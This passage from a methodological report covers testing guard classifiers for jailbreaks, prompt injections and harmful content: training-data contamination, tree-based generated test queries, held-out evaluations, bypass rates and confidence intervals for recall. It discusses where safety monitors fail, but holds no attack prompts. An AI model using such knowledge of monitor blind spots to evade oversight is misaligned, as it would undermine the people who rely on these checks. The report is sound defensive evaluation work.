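The zero can't be the best F1 over all thresholds, although Neves and colleagues label it that way, because flagging all 200 prompts would give an F1 of 0.67, with 50% precision and 100% recall. GuardNet, a combination of three small neural networks, scored only 0.71 on JBB-Behaviors while flagging 53% of the harmless prompts. On the 50 generated items, its F1 was 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at the best of many thresholds, which was chosen using those same items.

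### Removing test items that a model has seen

Developers with access to the training data can check for memorization directly. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* for a small guard model they had trained on Russian and English text. They searched the training data for copies or close matches of test items and found them for 27% of a set of Russian prompt injections, 21% of the prompts in the public Aegis-2.0 set, 10% of the attacks in the S-Eval benchmark and 3% of ToxicChat.

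Removing these items made little difference. F1 on the Aegis-2.0 prompts went from 0.8229 to 0.8230 without the exact matches, and to 0.809 under the strictest rule for close matches. The largest change was on S-Eval, where recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784. No other score changed by more than 0.017.

A short formula shows how much such a removal can matter:

fall in score = c · (a − A) / (1 − c)

Here A is the original score, c is the share of items removed and a is the score on those items. For S-Eval, the researchers removed a tenth of the attacks. Recall was 0.996 on those attacks and 0.806 on the full set. The formula gives 0.1 × (0.996 − 0.806) / 0.9, or about 0.02, so those attacks had raised total recall by only about two percentage points.

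This check misses some kinds of overlap. Only 0.07% of the Russian prompt injections matched the training text after translation into English, because the search compared words within one language. The remaining Russian items also came from a collection that had supplied training examples, so the model may have learned their style. Oblakov and colleagues therefore don't treat the model's recall of 0.999 on that set as an independent result.

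The final model wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies (56%) in a test set kept aside until development was over, compared with 4% and 19% on two sets used during development. The replies in the new set continued role-play scenes begun by jailbreak prompts, and this narrow style may explain the difference. Removing copied items from a test corrects its score on the kinds of items it already contains, but only new items can reveal errors on kinds it lacks.

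### Generated tests that find more failures

Generated data can also expose failures that other tests miss, if the developer plans its coverage carefully. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026; the method is also called NodeSynth) divides a topic such as self-harm into a three-level tree of categories. A language model proposes the first two levels, and experts review them. A second model, fine-tuned on 2,576 expert-written examples, adds the third.

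The system then searches the web for documents about each branch and extracts details such as the countries and occupations of the people affected. A language model uses the branch and these details to write test queries. The researchers sent the queries to four chat models and had another language model judge the replies. A reply about medical advice failed if it didn't disclose that the model was not a medical professional, and a reply about self-harm failed if the judge rated it as harmful or risky.

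The first two columns of figures are averages over the four chat models. The last gives the range over three guard models.

| Test queries | Medical failures | Self-harm failures | Self-harm queries labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 23.6% | 7.9% | 14–40% |
| Generic synthetic | 6.5% | 5.1% | 2–36% |
| Two-level tree | 24.9% | 13.8% | Not reported |
| Three-level tree | 29.8% | 16.5% | 47–73% |

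A developer who tested only with generic synthetic queries would have missed most of the medical failures. The third level of the tree added about five points for medical advice and three for self-harm, so most of the gain over generic queries came from the rest of the method. For medical advice, the method's advantage over human-written queries was much smaller, at only half a point for one chat model.

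The last column shows the share of queries that a guard model labels safe, which Rashid and colleagues call the bypass rate. Reviewers checked whether the queries were relevant to the topic, not whether they were harmful, so the bypass rate isn't a false negative rate. Some queries are framed as questions from researchers or healthcare workers, and a guard model may be right to allow them.

Their violation rate is the share of queries whose replies a guard model labels unsafe, so it depends on both the chat model's replies and the guard model. For the three-level tree, it was between 0.6% and 4.2%, far below the judge's failure rate of 16.5%. Rashid and colleagues see this gap as a deficiency in the guard models. But the judge could also mark a reply as risky because it lacked information about where to get help, which a guard model's policy may not require. In a manual check, the judge was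 wrong in 60 of 700 cases, so some of the gap may come from its mistakes.

These queries are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen, because developers can add as many difficult cases as they like to a search but need cases in their real proportions for an estimate. Each query is also labeled with its place in the tree, which helps developers locate the problem. For example, questions about malpractice liability and emergency procedures caused most of the medical failures.

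### A testing procedure

A developer can begin by leaving one kind of example out of the training data, testing the classifier on it, and repeating this for every kind. As in the experiments on probes and guard models described earlier, the result indicates how the classifier may do on a kind that nobody thought to generate. The developer also has to leave out everything that closely resembles the kind being tested. When Fomin left out one of two collections of plain harmful requests at a time, the probe was right on 71% of them. When Fomin left out both, accuracy fell to 45%, because the probe no longer had similar requests to learn from.

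The next step is to leave out one generator and test on its text. A sharp drop in recall suggests that the classifier has learned patterns specific to the other generators. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents connected to workplace software, applies both ideas. It excludes attacks through four products, including Slack and Salesforce, from training, and separately tests on attacks from an attacker absent from the training data. Neither test can reveal a gap that all the generators share.

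Developers should measure a classifier's false positive rate on real traffic, where harmless messages are plentiful. Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of one collection of ordinary instructions but 17.4% of real company emails, so the instructions would give a poor estimate for a product that reads email. Harmful messages are rare in real traffic, so reviewers mainly need to check the messages the classifier flags.

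The developer must also keep training examples out of this sample. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that its operators update as new threats appear. The test cases come from production traffic, excluding the 30 or more examples that seeded each update. The paper also tests on independently reproduced attacks to check that the gains aren't specific to the company's own traffic.

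People who did not write the generator's prompts or the list of categories should then write new cases, both harmful and harmless. They should not see the classifier's scores while they write, because if they revise each prompt until the classifier fails, the result will measure their persistence more than the classifier's recall. The developer can set some of these cases aside until the classifier is final, as Oblakov and colleagues did.

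### How many examples a rare kind needs

The last step is to report recall for each kind separately, with a measure of its uncertainty. One common choice is the 95% Wilson interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of harmful examples of that kind and z is 1.96. If a classifier catches 90% of the examples, the intervals are:

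| Harmful examples of the kind | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% |
| 20 | 18 | 70–97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% |

If a test has only ten examples of one kind of harmful message, the developer can't tell whether the classifier misses 2% of that kind or 40%. Several categories in Young's new set have only ten prompts. A random sample of 200 harmful messages would also contain about ten examples of a kind that makes up 5% of harmful traffic. If 0.05% of all messages are harmful, developers would have to sample about four million messages at random to find 100 examples of that kind. They therefore need people to write examples of rare kinds.

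A test with no errors still leaves the error rate uncertain. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n examples, the upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. The guard model in *AgentRedBench* flagged none of 110 harmless records shaped like real tool outputs, which gives a limit of 2.7%. At that rate, a million harmless records a day would produce about 27,000 false alarms daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

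These calculations assume that the examples are independent. A hundred rewrites of ten requests may contain little more information than the ten originals, because a classifier that misses one version will often miss the others.

A developer who tests a classifier on many kinds of harmful content is likely to see a low score on at least one by chance. Suppose the classifier has a true recall of 90% on each of 20 kinds, and the developer tests each with 20 examples. There is a 59% chance that measured recall will be 75% or lower on at least one kind. The developer should therefore retest the kind with the worst result on new examples before treating it as a blind spot.
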